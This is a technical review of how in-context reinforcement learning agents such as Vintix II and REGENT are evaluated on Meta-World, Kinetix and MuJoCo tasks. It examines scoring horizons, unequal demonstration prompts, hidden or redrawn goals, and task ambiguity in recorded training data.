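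The amount of experience allowed before scoring can reverse a ranking. For example, one agent might score 0, 0.5 and 1.0 in its first three episodes and 1.0 from then on, while another scores 0.7 every time without learning. The agent that learns ranks lower if scores are averaged over the first three episodes, because its average is 0.5, but it ranks higher if scoring starts after ten episodes of practice, when it scores 1.0.

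Giving every agent the same number of episodes does not give them equal experience, because the episodes differ in length. Three 500-step episodes contain as many steps as 15 of Vintix's 100-step episodes. Ten 500-step episodes contain 5,000 steps, more than Vintix II can hold in its context. Matching the number of steps instead lets the agent with shorter episodes start over more often, which gives it more chances to try a different plan.

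Experience also helps only if the agent can still access it. The model that Schmied and colleagues built stores every finished episode in an external memory and retrieves pieces that resemble the current situation. They compared it with Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, giving each of these a context of two episodes. In the maze game, an episode lasts up to 400 steps, so that context held at most 800 steps of history. All the methods played 30 episodes in each unseen maze, but only the model with the external memory improved over those episodes, reaching a reward of about 0.4, compared with 0.65 in the mazes it had trained on. By the end, most of the 30 episodes were no longer in the other methods' context. The result is good evidence for a large memory, but much weaker evidence about what the other two methods could do with a longer context.

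On the five unseen tasks of Meta-World's ML45, the same model scored considerably higher than the other methods, even though neither it nor the others improved from episode to episode. Allowing more experience before scoring would probably have changed little here, whereas in the maze game the extra experience was essential.

### Choosing the best number of episodes

In its comparison with JAT and REGENT, the first Vintix paper allows Vintix a different amount of experience on each task. Polubarov and colleagues let the model play until it reached its best performance, then averaged its score over 100 episodes. They took the JAT and REGENT scores from the original papers, so they did not choose a stopping point for those agents in the same way.

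Picking the best point raises a score in two ways, one of which is luck. Suppose an agent's true level stays at 0.80, single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, and researchers average 100 episodes at each of ten points. The averages still vary by about 0.03, and the highest will typically be about 0.85. Choosing the best point separately for every task raises each task's score by a similar amount, so averaging over many tasks does not remove the effect. Scoring the agent on new episodes played after the choice would remove it.

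The other way does not depend on luck. If an agent gets better and then worse, the chosen score records its peak. If it needs five episodes on one task and 50 on another, it is scored after five on the first and 50 on the second. Someone using the agent on a new task would not know beforehand how many episodes it needs. The score is a fair measure of how good the agent can get, but not of how good it will be after, say, ten episodes.

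A score taken at an agent's best point also leaves out how fast it learned. When Polubarov and colleagues changed the gravity and viscosity in MuJoCo, Vintix still came close to the demonstrator but took more episodes. Its best score barely reflects this delay, while a score after a few episodes could have shown a substantial drop. They also trained a version of Vintix without rewards, which improved more slowly on Meta-World and finished lower, so the measured value of the reward signal depends partly on when the agents are scored.

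A single score can depend heavily on which run is reported. For unlocking a door, one of Vintix's unseen tasks, the paper's text describes a run in which the model reaches 47% of the demonstrator's level and presents it as an example of success. The table of results for all tasks gives 0.21 for the same task, with a spread of 0.26.

### Demonstrations against the agent's own experience

Vintix II lets us compare a cold start with a prompted run on the same model and tasks. The difference is large on the five unseen tasks of ML45. The table also includes the first Vintix model, which started cold.

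| Unseen task | Vintix, cold start | Vintix II, cold start | Vintix II, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Closing a box | −0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Locking a door | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Unlocking a door | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Inserting an object by hand | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Vintix II nearly matches the demonstrator on three of the five tasks when it is given demonstrations. Without them, it makes real progress only on locking a door, and on average it does little better than its predecessor. The model can evidently produce the right movements for those three tasks, so without demonstrations it lacks a way to discover them. Polubarov and colleagues likewise write that their model's ability to explore during the test remains limited. They also cite earlier work arguing that adapting to ML45's unseen tasks is unrealistic without extra information.

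The difficulty of ML45 cannot fully explain the gap, because the same gap appears on the training tasks. With demonstrations, Vintix II matches the demonstrator on all 45 of them. From a cold start, it scores 0.2 or less on nine, including pushing a coffee mug, inserting a peg and sweeping an object into a hole, even though it trained on all nine with other goal positions. A demonstration shows both the task and the goal position, and on these nine tasks the agent apparently fails to work out one or the other by itself.

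The first Vintix model scored at least 0.75 on each of those nine tasks from a cold start. Its method, Algorithm Distillation, may explore better than the one behind Vintix II, but the older model also had the best number of episodes for each task and twice the context, and its goals moved between episodes instead of staying fixed. The scores cannot show which of these differences made the older model look better.

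Vintix II scores zero on picking from a bin and closing a box, with or without demonstrations, so its problem on these tasks is not just a failure to explore. Either it cannot extract the necessary movements from the prompt or it cannot carry them out precisely enough.

The averages in the other eight domains are similar, but there are large differences between some tasks. In Sinergym, the suite for heating and cooling buildings, demonstrations raise Vintix II's score on one unseen September task from −0.1 to 0.7. In Controlgym, they raise its score on a problem based on the Schrödinger equation from −4.5, far worse than random control, to 1.0. On two other unseen Controlgym tasks, it scores 1.0 with or without demonstrations.

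On the Industrial-Benchmark, by contrast, the model does slightly worse with a prompt. It scores 1.0 at all five unseen setpoints from a cold start, but with a prompt it drops to 0.8 at one and 0.9 at another. This may be because the prompt stays at 2,500 steps, whereas an agent that starts cold can build up to 4,096 steps of its own. The cold-start agent therefore begins with less context but may end with more.

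### Unequal prompts and the comparison with REGENT

The prompted agents did not all receive the same number of demonstrations either. On Meta-World, where an episode has 100 steps, the prompts compare as follows:

| Agent | Prompt on unseen tasks | Prompt on training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vintix | 5,000 steps (50 episodes) | 5,000 steps (50 episodes) |
| Vintix II | 2,500 steps (25 episodes) | 2,500 steps (25 episodes) |
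| REGENT | 25 episodes (2,500 steps) | 100 episodes (10,000 steps) |

Polubarov and colleagues limited Vintix II to 2,500 steps to match REGENT on ML45. They could not have matched REGENT's 100 episodes on the training tasks, because Vintix II must hold the entire prompt in its context, which has room for 40 episodes. REGENT's library of demonstrations can be much larger than its context.

On the unseen ML45 tasks, Vintix II beat the prompted version of Vintix by 63% with half as many demonstrations. The unequal prompts favoured Vintix, so they cannot explain Vintix II's lead. On the training tasks, Vintix II reached 85% of the demonstrator's level from a cold start, 3% better than REGENT with 100 expert episodes. But goals were redrawn between episodes only for REGENT, so the two agents faced different problems.

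The direct comparison on ML45's unseen tasks has equal prompts and equal horizons. Vintix II comes out 8.2% ahead of REGENT there, but this lead is less secure than it looks. The task scores in the table above give Vintix II an interquartile mean of about 0.66, which would put REGENT at roughly 0.6. Yet the first Vintix paper lists these REGENT scores for the same five tasks:

- 0.67 for picking from a bin
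- 0.93 for closing a box
- 0.85 for locking a door
- 0.90 for unlocking a door
- 0.82 for inserting an object by hand

Their interquartile mean is about 0.86. By these figures, REGENT would be well ahead of Vintix II, mainly because it succeeds on the two tasks where Vintix II scores zero. But the two sets of figures may come from runs with different numbers of demonstrations, so it is unclear which agent is better on ML45 until someone runs both under one protocol.

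### Does a longer prompt help?

Polubarov and colleagues also varied the prompt size directly, from 500 to 4,000 steps of demonstrations, on all 46 unseen tasks. Scores rose with prompt size in Meta-World, the Industrial-Benchmark and Sinergym, and stayed about the same in the other seven domains. On Meta-World, Vintix II improved slightly faster than REGENT as the number of demonstrations grew, but Vintix II ran out of context beyond 40 demonstrations, while REGENT can use more. The gap between the two could therefore be different at five demonstrations than at 25.

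A smaller experiment shows that the model responds to even a short prompt. The researchers held an observation fixed, gave the model between 0 and 500 steps of demonstrations, and drew 100 actions at each prompt size. The actions were widely spread with no context and became concentrated in narrow peaks as the prompt grew. Posterior sampling should behave this way, since more evidence leaves fewer plausible tasks. The narrowing shows that the model becomes more certain, but a model can become certain of the wrong action.

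The flat curves are harder to interpret. Polubarov and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations are already enough in these domains. That explanation fits MetaDrive, where the model drives about as well as the demonstrator with or without a prompt. It does not fit HumEnv or Bi-DexHands, where extra demonstrations don't help even though the model has a lot of room to improve on unseen tasks. In HumEnv, the suite with the simulated human body, the prompted scores on the three unseen tasks are 0.2, 0.0 and 0.1. In Bi-DexHands, the best prompted score on an unseen task is 0.3, and the model does worse than random at closing a door outward.

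## What changes when the goal is redrawn between episodes?

More experience helps an agent only if what it learns in one episode is still true in the next. In Meta-World, this depends on whether the simulator keeps the goal in place or draws a new position when it resets the arm. It drew a new position at every reset for JAT, REGENT and the first Vintix model, but kept the old one for Vintix II. Whether the agent's observation includes the goal's coordinates matters just as much.

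### The ML1 protocol

ML1 tests an agent on new object and goal positions within a single task family, such as pushing. Yu and colleagues hide the goal's coordinates, so the agent has to find the goal by trial and error.

An agent can use its memory of earlier episodes to find the goal only if the goal stays in place for the whole trial. Suppose that in the first episode the reward rises as the gripper moves to the far left. If the goal is still there in the second episode, the agent can go straight to it. If the goal has moved, an agent that relies on its memory will go to the wrong place. In the original experiments, RL² kept its memory across the episodes of a task and generalised to new positions better than the two other methods, though Yu and colleagues saw room for improvement even on this simple test.

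### Visible or hidden, fixed or redrawn

An experiment can hide the goal without fixing it, or fix it without hiding it. The four combinations test different abilities:

| | Goal stays fixed through the trial | New goal at every reset |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden goal** | Finding the goal and remembering it (ML1) | Finding a goal from scratch within each episode |
| **Visible goal** | Carrying out the movement for one known position | Carrying out the movement for many known positions |

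Consider a task with four equally likely goals, in which the agent has time to try only one of them per episode. The best possible agent has these chances of success:

| Episode | Hidden, fixed | Hidden, redrawn | Visible, fixed or redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 100% |

When the goal is hidden and fixed, the best agent tries a new place after each failure and returns to the goal once it has found it. It can try n of the four places by episode n, so its chance of success in that episode is n/4. Over four episodes it averages 62.5%, while an agent without memory that always tries the same place averages 25%. In the other columns, an agent without memory does as well as the best agent, so remembering where the goal is helps only when the goal is both hidden and fixed.

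The value of demonstrations also differs in each case. If the goal is hidden but fixed, one successful demonstration at that goal raises the agent's chance to 100% from the first episode. If the goal is hidden and redrawn, a hundred demonstrations at earlier goals leave it at 25%. If the goal is visible, demonstrations can show the agent how to move, but they give it no new information about where to go.

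Meta-World is more forgiving than this example, because the reward changes with distance and the agent can search within an episode. How much searching lowers the average score then depends on whether the agent has to search once or in every episode. In the earlier example, the demonstrator finishes at step 20 and the agent needs 60 more steps to search, so the agent's normalised score is 0.25 at a horizon of 100. If the goal stays in place and the agent remembers it, the next two episodes can score 1.0, for an average of 0.75 over three episodes. If the goal moves, the average stays at 0.25. At a horizon of 500 the two averages are 0.96 and 0.88, so the difference is small when episodes are long.

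An agent trained on 45 families without task labels also has to work out whether it should be pushing, pulling or lifting. Its earlier episodes help with that even if the goal moves at every reset, so a rising score does not prove that the agent is learning where the goal is.

### What JAT, REGENT and the first Vintix did

Polubarov and colleagues found that, unlike in ML1, goals in the first Vintix and REGENT changed between episodes during both training data collection and testing. They traced this difference to JAT, whose data include all of REGENT's training data.

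Gallouédec and colleagues do not state whether the agents that generated the JAT data could see the goal, but they probably could. The data come from MT50, Meta-World's multi-task test with all 50 families, and the goal is normally visible in Meta-World's multi-task tests.

The demonstrators' returns point the same way. On the pushing task, JAT's demonstrator averaged 750.6 with a spread of 44.0. Since a solved step pays 10, the spread is worth only four or five solved steps. A policy that had to search for a new hidden goal in every episode would hardly finish so early and so consistently. (The demonstrator for reaching was less steady, at 681.4 with a spread of 133.7. That tells us less, because a policy that simply moved to the middle of the goal area could still collect a fair amount of reward.)

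Gallouédec and colleagues also trained a version of JAT on ten Meta-World tasks without showing it any rewards. It still reached 97.6% of the demonstrators' level, by interquartile mean. If the goals had been both hidden and redrawn, the model could have found them only by luck or by inferring them from the objects. In some families the objects may be enough, since a drawer's position largely determines where its handle has to go. The result therefore supports the view that the goal was visible, but doesn't prove it.

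If the goal was visible, JAT, REGENT and the first Vintix belong in the "visible, redrawn" case. Their scores then measure how well one network can carry out many movements at many positions. That is a reasonable thing to test, and JAT was built as a multi-task agent, so it did not need to follow ML1. But the scores do not show that any of these agents can discover a goal.

A visible goal would also help explain why retrieval works so well. Sridhar and colleagues feed Meta-World's observations into REGENT's search unmodified. If those observations contain the goal's coordinates, the closest recorded state will tend to have a goal close to the current one, and copying its action will move the arm in roughly the right direction. Redrawing the goals between demonstrations would then help by adding examples for different goal positions to the library.

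Sridhar and colleagues prove a bound that makes the role of coverage explicit. For discrete actions, the expected return of REGENT falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

min{H, H²(1 − e^(−λd))},

where H is the horizon, λ is a constant that they set to 10, and d measures how far a state can be from the nearest demonstrated one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is too loose to predict scores. At 100 steps it is informative only if d is below about 0.001, and Meta-World's actions are continuous anyway. But it shows why coverage matters: when the goal is visible and keeps moving, the demonstrations have to cover goal positions as well as positions of the arm and the objects. If every demonstration had the same goal as the test, the same number of them would cover the relevant states more densely.

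### The correction in Vintix II

For Vintix II, Polubarov and colleagues kept the goal fixed across resets in both the training data and the tests, changing it only when they re-created the environment. They also made sure that no test goal appeared among the training goals. The 45 training families could therefore serve as a test of adaptation to new goals, much like ML1.

The price was far less variety in training. Polubarov and colleagues say that their model saw "orders of magnitude fewer" goal positions than its predecessors, and the size of the datasets gives a rough idea of what this means:

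| Agent | Episodes per family in the training data | Goal between episodes | Goal positions per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAT | 10,000 | Redrawn | Up to 10,000 |
| REGENT | 1,000 | Redrawn | Up to 1,000 |
| Vintix | About 14,900 | Redrawn | Up to about 14,900 |
| Vintix II | About 14,900 | Fixed | Perhaps 15 |

The figure of 15 is an estimate that assumes each training history has one goal and still contains 1,000 episodes, as in the first Vintix paper. If the estimate is about right, Vintix II was trained on fewer positions per family than the 50 in ML1. This could be one reason it fails from a cold start on several families that the first Vintix handled well.

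Polubarov and colleagues conclude that their model faced a harder test, and in one respect it certainly did, because it had to generalise from fewer positions to new ones. But keeping the goal fixed can also make the test easier. In the four-goal example with a hidden goal, it raises the best possible average over four episodes from 25% to 62.5%. Which effect is larger depends on whether the model could see the goal.

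The correction would also matter a lot for training if the goal were hidden. Because Vintix II trains on steps in random order, it could not have handled a hidden goal that moved between episodes. The same gripper position would have earned a high reward in one step and a low reward in another, and the model could not have inferred which reward applied to the current goal. With a fixed goal, all the rewards in the context are evidence about the same location.

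### Could Vintix II see the goal?

In Kinetix, Polubarov and colleagues removed the colours from the observations so that the model would have to infer the reward from its context. For Meta-World, they describe fixing the goal but don't mention blanking its coordinates. If the coordinates were still in the observation, the correction changed Vintix II's Meta-World setup from "visible, redrawn" to "visible, fixed". The best agent in the four-goal example succeeds every time in both cases.

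The scores do not settle the matter, but they give some reason for doubt. Yu and colleagues ran ML1 on three families, and on these JAT and Vintix II scored as follows without demonstrations:

| Family | JAT | Vintix II, cold start |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.34 | 0.8 |
| Pushing | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Picking up and placing | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Both models do better at pushing than at reaching, although reaching should be the easiest of the three families if the main difficulty were finding a hidden goal. The reward in reaching depends directly on the distance between the gripper and the goal, whereas in pushing the agent learns much less about the goal until the object moves. One explanation is that all three families look much alike at the start, with a small object on the table, and both models tend to treat this scene as a pushing task. They would then be unsure what to do with the goal rather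 than where it is. Picking up an object is also harder than pushing it, so the pattern fits more than one explanation.

The researchers could test whether the model remembers where the goal was or reads the goal's coordinates by letting it practise until its score levels off, then moving the goal without clearing the context. An agent that had found a hidden goal and remembered it would go to the old position, and its score would drop until it found the new one, whereas an agent that reads the coordinates would carry on almost as before.

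### What the 85% result measures

Polubarov and colleagues present Vintix II's cold-start score of 85% on the 45 training families as its ML1 result, but their test differs from the original ML1. Yu and colleagues trained each agent on a single family, so the agent never had to identify whether the task was to reach or push. Vintix II had to identify the family as well as the goal, which makes its test harder. But its average also includes many families in which hiding the goal would make little difference. Vintix II matched the demonstrator on all six tasks that involve opening or closing a door, a drawer or a faucet, where the object's position already indicates roughly where it has to go.

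The 85% is also an interquartile mean, which leaves out the 11 weakest families, all with scores of 0.4 or less. These include picking and placing, pushing an object back towards the robot, and sweeping an object into a hole. A plain average of the published task scores is about 71%, and the average for the three original ML1 families is 63%. The 85% therefore describes the model's typical performance across Meta-World fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the families in which finding the goal is the main problem.

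Vintix II's success on all 45 families when given demonstrations is less surprising if the goal is fixed. The protocol implies that the demonstrations and the test share the same goal. If they do, the demonstrations show the model almost exactly the movement it needs. Sridhar and colleagues' simple copier, which replays the action from the closest recorded state, would be a useful baseline. If it also scored close to 1.0, Vintix II's scores with demonstrations would be weak evidence of anything beyond copying.

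### The comparison with REGENT

It is tempting to read Vintix II's 3-point lead over REGENT on these families as a win for learning from one's own experience over learning from demonstrations. But the two agents differed in their training goals, their test goals and whether the goal moved, as well as in their method. Some of these differences favoured REGENT and others favoured Vintix II:

- REGENT trained on up to 1,000 goal positions per family, which probably made new positions easier for it than for Vintix II.
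- Vintix II could reuse what it had learned about a goal in later episodes, while REGENT faced a new goal each time.
- REGENT's 100 demonstrations were spread over many goals. At a single fixed goal, the same library would have contained many more examples of the exact movement.
- The demonstrators for Vintix II were stronger on some families, which lowers its normalised scores relative to REGENT's.

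If both agents could see the goal, Vintix II still did well, since it roughly matched REGENT without demonstrations and with far fewer training goals. But the result would show skilled control at new positions rather than the discovery of a goal. If only REGENT could see the goal, Vintix II's result would be much more impressive. In either case, the two evaluations differ in so many ways that a lead of only 3 points gives no reason to expect Vintix II to stay ahead if both agents faced the same goals.

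The same problem affects Vintix II's 8.2% lead over REGENT on the unseen tasks of ML45. Both agents received 25 demonstrations, but REGENT's covered as many as 25 different goals, while Vintix II's presumably all showed the goal it was about to face. Vintix II therefore probably had more information about its goal.

A fair comparison would give both agents the same training goals and the same separate set of test goals, and would run each test twice, once with the goal coordinates visible and once with them set to zero. REGENT's demonstrations would come from the test goal. The drop in score without the coordinates would then show how well each agent can find a goal, separately from how well it controls the arm.

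### How other papers set up ML1

McLean and colleagues built ML1 into Meta-World+ as separate training and test environments for any family the user chooses. They also mention that some earlier papers distinguished "fixed" and "conditioned" versions of the suite, a distinction absent from the current release. Yu and colleagues describe MT50's goal positions as fixed, whereas McLean and colleagues test each MT50 task at 50 goal locations. Readers therefore need more than the benchmark's name to know whether goals varied in an experiment.

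Researchers have often tested how well transformer-based agents adapt on ML1 rather than on the larger sets. McLean and colleagues point to AMAGO-2 as an example and note that current methods struggle less with new goals in one family than with new families. An agent can therefore do well on ML1 and poorly on ML45, and Vintix II's cold-start scores show the same gap.

Even when the goal is hidden and stays fixed between episodes, papers' different scoring rules can change the result. In the four-goal example, the best agent would average 50% over its first three episodes, which AMAGO-2's scores cover, and 100% after the ten practice episodes that McLean and colleagues allow. If the hidden goal moved at every reset, the best agent would score 25% under both rules.

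## What must an agent infer when cues to the reward are hidden?

When experimenters hide the goal coordinates in Meta-World, an agent can locate the goal only through its rewards. Older tests on MuJoCo robots use a simpler version of this problem, in which the agent must infer either a single number or which of two directions is correct. In these tests, researchers can calculate exactly how much each reward reveals, and therefore how quickly a good agent could adapt.

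### Target speeds and directions in MuJoCo

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on MuJoCo's half-cheetah and ant. In one test, the robot has to run at a target speed g, which the experimenters draw at random between 0 and 2 for the cheetah and between 0 and 3 for the ant. The observation contains no trace of the target. Ignoring control costs, the reward is

r = −|v − g|,

where v is the robot's current speed. Suppose the cheetah runs at 1.0 and receives −0.5. The target is half a unit away, so g is either 0.5 or 1.5. The cheetah speeds up to 1.2 and receives −0.3, which means that g is 0.9 or 1.5. Only 1.5 fits both rewards, so two steps are enough to identify the task. An agent that has learned that targets are never negative needs only one step, because the reward for standing still is −g. Control costs barely complicate this, since the agent knows its own actions and can add the cost back.

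The direction test is even simpler. *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2018), which presents a relative of MAML called CAVIA, describes the reward as the robot's speed in the chosen direction, so a moving robot can tell from the sign of one reward whether it is going the right way. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) calls both tests simplistic because there are only two directions, the range of speeds is small, and the best policies for different tasks are similar.

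A fixed policy can therefore get a fair score. A cheetah that always runs at 1.0 misses its target by 0.5 on average, so it loses 100 points over a 200-step episode. Standing still loses 200 on average, and running at the target speed loses none, so the fixed policy gets halfway from the score for standing still to a perfect score without adapting. *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) reports a similar compromise in MAML. For cheetah targets between 0.6 and 1.1, the policy was already at its best before adaptation, and the gradient step made it worse. An average over all targets would hide this, so it helps to see scores before and after adaptation for each target.

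The tests also measure how an agent uses information more than how it finds it. In the CAVIA experiments, which follow the setup of Finn and colleagues, the agent collects 20 episodes of 200 steps for each gradient update in training. It therefore gathers 4,000 steps of experience to learn a fact that two steps can reveal. An agent that reads its rewards from its context could in principle adapt within the first episode.

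*Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network* (2025) uses a harder version, in which the cheetah trains on targets from 0 to 3 and is tested on −2. Standing still earns −2, which an agent used to positive targets would take to mean g = 2. Running forward at 0.5 earns −2.5, but would earn −1.5 if the target were 2. The agent can still infer the task from the rewards, but it has to give up the assumption, true throughout training, that targets are never negative, and then run backwards.

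### When most rewards are zero

In all these tests the reward is dense, meaning that it changes with almost everything the robot does. A sparse reward is zero except close to the goal, so each zero rules out only the agent's current location, and the agent has to explore.

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) presents PEARL, which uses posterior sampling. The agent samples one plausible task and acts as if it were the real one. Five of the paper's six MuJoCo test families hide a direction, speed or goal location, and the sixth varies the robot's physical parameters. In a separate navigation test with sparse rewards, PEARL needed about five episodes on average before it began to adapt.

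An agent that guesses one task at a time searches inefficiently. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), use a task in which the goal is somewhere on a semicircle and the agent gets a reward only near it. The best plan is to sweep along the whole semicircle in the first episode and go straight to the goal in the second. An agent like PEARL instead heads directly for one possible goal per episode. With ten equally likely goals, it needs 5.5 episodes on average to find the right one, even if it never repeats a guess.

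Polubarov and colleagues interpret Vintix II's behaviour as posterior sampling too. This strategy loses little when rewards are dense, since even a wrong guess produces useful evidence, but it can waste whole episodes when they are sparse. Vintix II also samples a new action at every step, so it may not keep one guess long enough to test it.

### Removing the colours in Kinetix

Kinetix gives a small dense reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together and a large one when they touch. Polubarov and colleagues left out the colours for Vintix II, so the model is meant to infer from its context which shapes should touch.

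In principle, this creates an inference problem. Ignoring the walls, a layout with three loose shapes can represent nine different tasks. If one shape is neutral, any of three pairs could be the one that has to touch. If one is red, there are six ways to assign green, blue and red. The dense reward would narrow these down quickly, because if it is positive on a step when only one pair of shapes moved closer together, that pair has to touch. But the reward doesn't show which shape is red. The agent can discover that directly only by touching the red shape with the green one, which ends the episode with a reward of −1.

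Even with the cues hidden, a level's layout may reveal each shape's role. Matthews and colleagues define a level as a particular initial state, so each handmade level has one assignment of roles. Vintix II trained on 42 such levels, with about 26,000 episodes per level on average. It could still see the shapes, their positions and the joints between them, so it could recognise a level from its layout and reproduce what the demonstrator did there without working out which shape was green.

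The training objective doesn't penalize a model for ignoring the rewards. If the layout already determines the demonstrator's action, using the rewards doesn't help the model predict it.

### Does success in the first episode mean recognition?

On the Kinetix training levels, Vintix II performs nearly as well as the demonstrator in its first episode. Its published cold-start scores are 1.0 on 33 of the 42 levels, including all eight small ones. We would expect this from a model that recognises the levels.

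This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a whole episode is too long for its score to separate recognition from fast inference. The recorded Kinetix episodes last 57 steps on average, and an agent could use the dense reward to identify the right pair of shapes within a few steps. That short delay would hardly affect the score, because the main reward is the same whether the shapes touch early or late.

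The first action would be more informative, because the model chooses it before receiving any reward. If the model reliably starts with the right movement on levels where a different assignment of roles would require a different movement, it must be using the layout. A plot of the model's action choices on Kinetix levels with an empty context, like those Polubarov and colleagues made for Meta-World and other domains, would help show whether it does.

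The HumEnv tasks all use the same simulated human body and the same observation and action formats, but their reward functions differ. The body starts from varied poses, so the starting state should reveal little about the task. Vintix II averages only about 0.47 from a cold start on the 12 HumEnv tasks in its training data. Three of these tasks have names that suggest the body must stand still or move in a set direction at a set speed, much like the old MuJoCo tests. The model scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on them.

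A human body is hard to control, so these low scores may not come from a failure to infer the reward. But the model scores 1.0 on one crouching task and 0.9 on a crawling task, so it can control the body well in some cases. The contrast with Kinetix is consistent with Vintix II relying heavily on recognising its surroundings.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test this on familiar Kinetix layouts by changing the colours, the rewards and the roles separately. The two explanations predict different results:

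| Colours | Rewards | Roles | If the model recognises layouts | If the model infers roles from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Kept | Original | High score | High score |
| Shown | Blanked | Original | High score | High score, because the colours show the roles |
| Hidden | Kept | Original | High score | High score after a few steps |
| Hidden | Blanked | Original | High score | Low score |
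| Hidden | Kept | Swapped | Low score that stays low | Low score at first, then improvement |

Polubarov and colleagues report only the combination in the third row, where both explanations predict success. Their other analyses vary how much context the model receives, but not the colours, rewards or roles. No one else appears to have published these controls for Vintix II.

Showing the colours requires a new model, since the existing one has no input for them. Replacing all rewards with zeros could lower a model's score simply because its training included no such contexts, so comparing it with a second model trained without rewards would make a drop easier to interpret. Swapping the roles can make a level impossible, so a demonstrator should first solve the new version.

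The role swap would be the strongest test, because the old movement would then lead to the wrong result. A model that learns from its rewards should change its movement, while one that only recognises the layout should repeat the old one. Vintix II scores much lower on most of the held-out Kinetix levels, but those levels also require new movements, so they can't replace a test on familiar layouts.

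### What the first Vintix model gained from rewards

The closest published evidence comes from the first Vintix model. Polubarov and colleagues trained three versions and tested them from a cold start on the MuJoCo and Meta-World training tasks. The version trained on the full data reached 0.97 on MuJoCo and 0.95 on Meta-World. The version trained only on expert demonstrations levelled off at about 0.8. The third, trained on the full histories without rewards, did worse than the full-data version and improved more slowly on Meta-World.

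Polubarov and colleagues conclude that rewards are essential for effective improvement during the test. The result does show that rewards help. What they help with is less clear, because of how the training histories were made. At each step, the recorded action is a mixture:

a = (1 − ε) a_D + ε u,

where a_D is the demonstrator's action, u is a random action, and ε falls from 1 to 0 over the history. Suppose the demonstrator would choose 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. When ε is 0.5, the recorded action is 0.4 on average, since the random part averages zero. Vintix learns to minimise its squared error, so its best prediction is also 0.4. Once ε has reached zero, its best prediction is 0.8.

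The model therefore benefits from being able to estimate how far the noise has faded, and high recent rewards are a good sign that it has. Rewards could improve the score in this way even if they carried no information about which task the model faces. The same mechanism might produce part of the rise from episode to episode, as the model moves from weak versions of the right actions to full-strength ones. This explanation is especially plausible on MuJoCo, because only two of the 11 training tasks, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup, share a body. In the others, the model can largely tell what to do from the robot or apparatus itself.

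The version trained only on demonstrations scored 0.15 to 0.17 below the full model, and there are two possible reasons. It saw few mistakes, so it had little chance to learn what low rewards mean. It also saw few of the awkward states that follow mistakes, so it might not know how to recover from them. On MuJoCo its score stayed about the same from episode to episode, but on Meta-World it rose, so a score can evidently rise without examples of improvement in the training data. The extra context may have helped the model tell the 45 Meta-World families apart.

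Experimenters could separate these uses of rewards by keeping a history's progress from poor to good behaviour but changing which behaviour earns the reward. A model that uses rewards only to judge the noise would continue towards the behaviour that was originally rewarded.

### When recorded data make rewards unnecessary

An agent may still be able to identify its task after the task label is removed from the observation if the training data contain a substitute for that label. Dorfman and colleagues studied this problem for agents that learn from the logs of other agents, each trained on a different task. They call it MDP ambiguity, after the Markov decision processes that formally define the tasks.

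A room contains a blue circle and a yellow circle. In one task the reward is in the blue circle, and in the other it is in the yellow one. A separate agent is trained on each task and walks to the circle with the reward. The agents' combined logs contain rewards in both circles, but no visits to a circle without a reward. The data could equally come from a single task with rewards in both places. A model can predict every reward in the logs from position alone, so learning that a reward in one circle means no reward in the other would not improve its predictions.

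Dorfman and colleagues give a condition under which this cannot happen. For any two training tasks i and j, there must be a state s and action a that appear in the data from both and produce different results. If the tasks differ only in reward, this means

R_i(s, a) ≠ R_j(s, a), with P_i(s, a) > 0 and P_j(s, a) > 0,

where R is the reward and P is the probability of finding that state and action in a task's data. If every pair of tasks has such an overlap, no single task can explain the data from both.

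The target-speed test usually meets this condition. A cheetah learning to run at a speed of 1.5 will pass through 0.5 on the way and receive a reward of −1, while a cheetah with a target of 0.5 receives 0 at that speed. The semicircle test does not meet it when each recorded agent goes straight to its own goal. This is less of a problem for an agent that gathers new data during training, because it can explore places where the tasks differ.

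The remedy is to record the same behaviour under different tasks. In policy replaying, the researchers run every task with policies picked at random from all the trained agents, so the agent that learned to walk to blue also walks there when the reward is in yellow. This guarantees enough overlap as long as each original policy visited a state that distinguishes its task from the others. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are known, the researchers can instead take a path already recorded in one task and calculate the rewards it would have earned in another, which Dorfman and colleagues call reward relabelling. The walk to blue then appears both with and without a reward at the end, so the model has to use the reward to tell the tasks apart.

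They tested the remedy on seven problems. Without it, performance was poor on the four where the original data lacked overlap, including the semicircle, where the agent inferred that the goal was at the first point it visited on the arc. With relabelled data, the agent learned to sweep the semicircle even though the recorded agents had gone straight to their goals. It also collected more reward in its first two episodes than PEARL, which had the advantage of gathering its own data in training. On the other three problems, including the target-speed test, the remedy made little difference, as the theory predicts.

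Relabelling does not make up for a narrow set of recorded paths. In a version of the semicircle task with the ant robot, the average return was 171.8 when the recorded agents had started from many places and 99.2 when they had always started from the same one. Adding a stronger method for learning from recorded data raised the lower return only to 112.4. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that relabelling a path for a selected task worked better than relabelling it for a random one, but the aim was to learn faster from new experience, not to remove ambiguity.

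In the first Vintix paper, Polubarov and colleagues took a smaller precaution by normalising the observations and rescaling the rewards so that raw values would reveal less about the task. They report that this improved performance significantly. The noise in their histories also helps to create overlap between tasks. In Meta-World, for example, reaching and pushing start from similar scenes, and during the random early part of each history the agent can reach similar states that earn different rewards.

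In Kinetix, noise varies what happens within a level but never turns one layout into another, so the recorded states from different layouts remain separate. The theory of Dorfman and colleagues assumes that all tasks share the same starting states, so it does not strictly apply. Its central problem remains, however, because a single rule that links each layout to its rewards can explain all the data.

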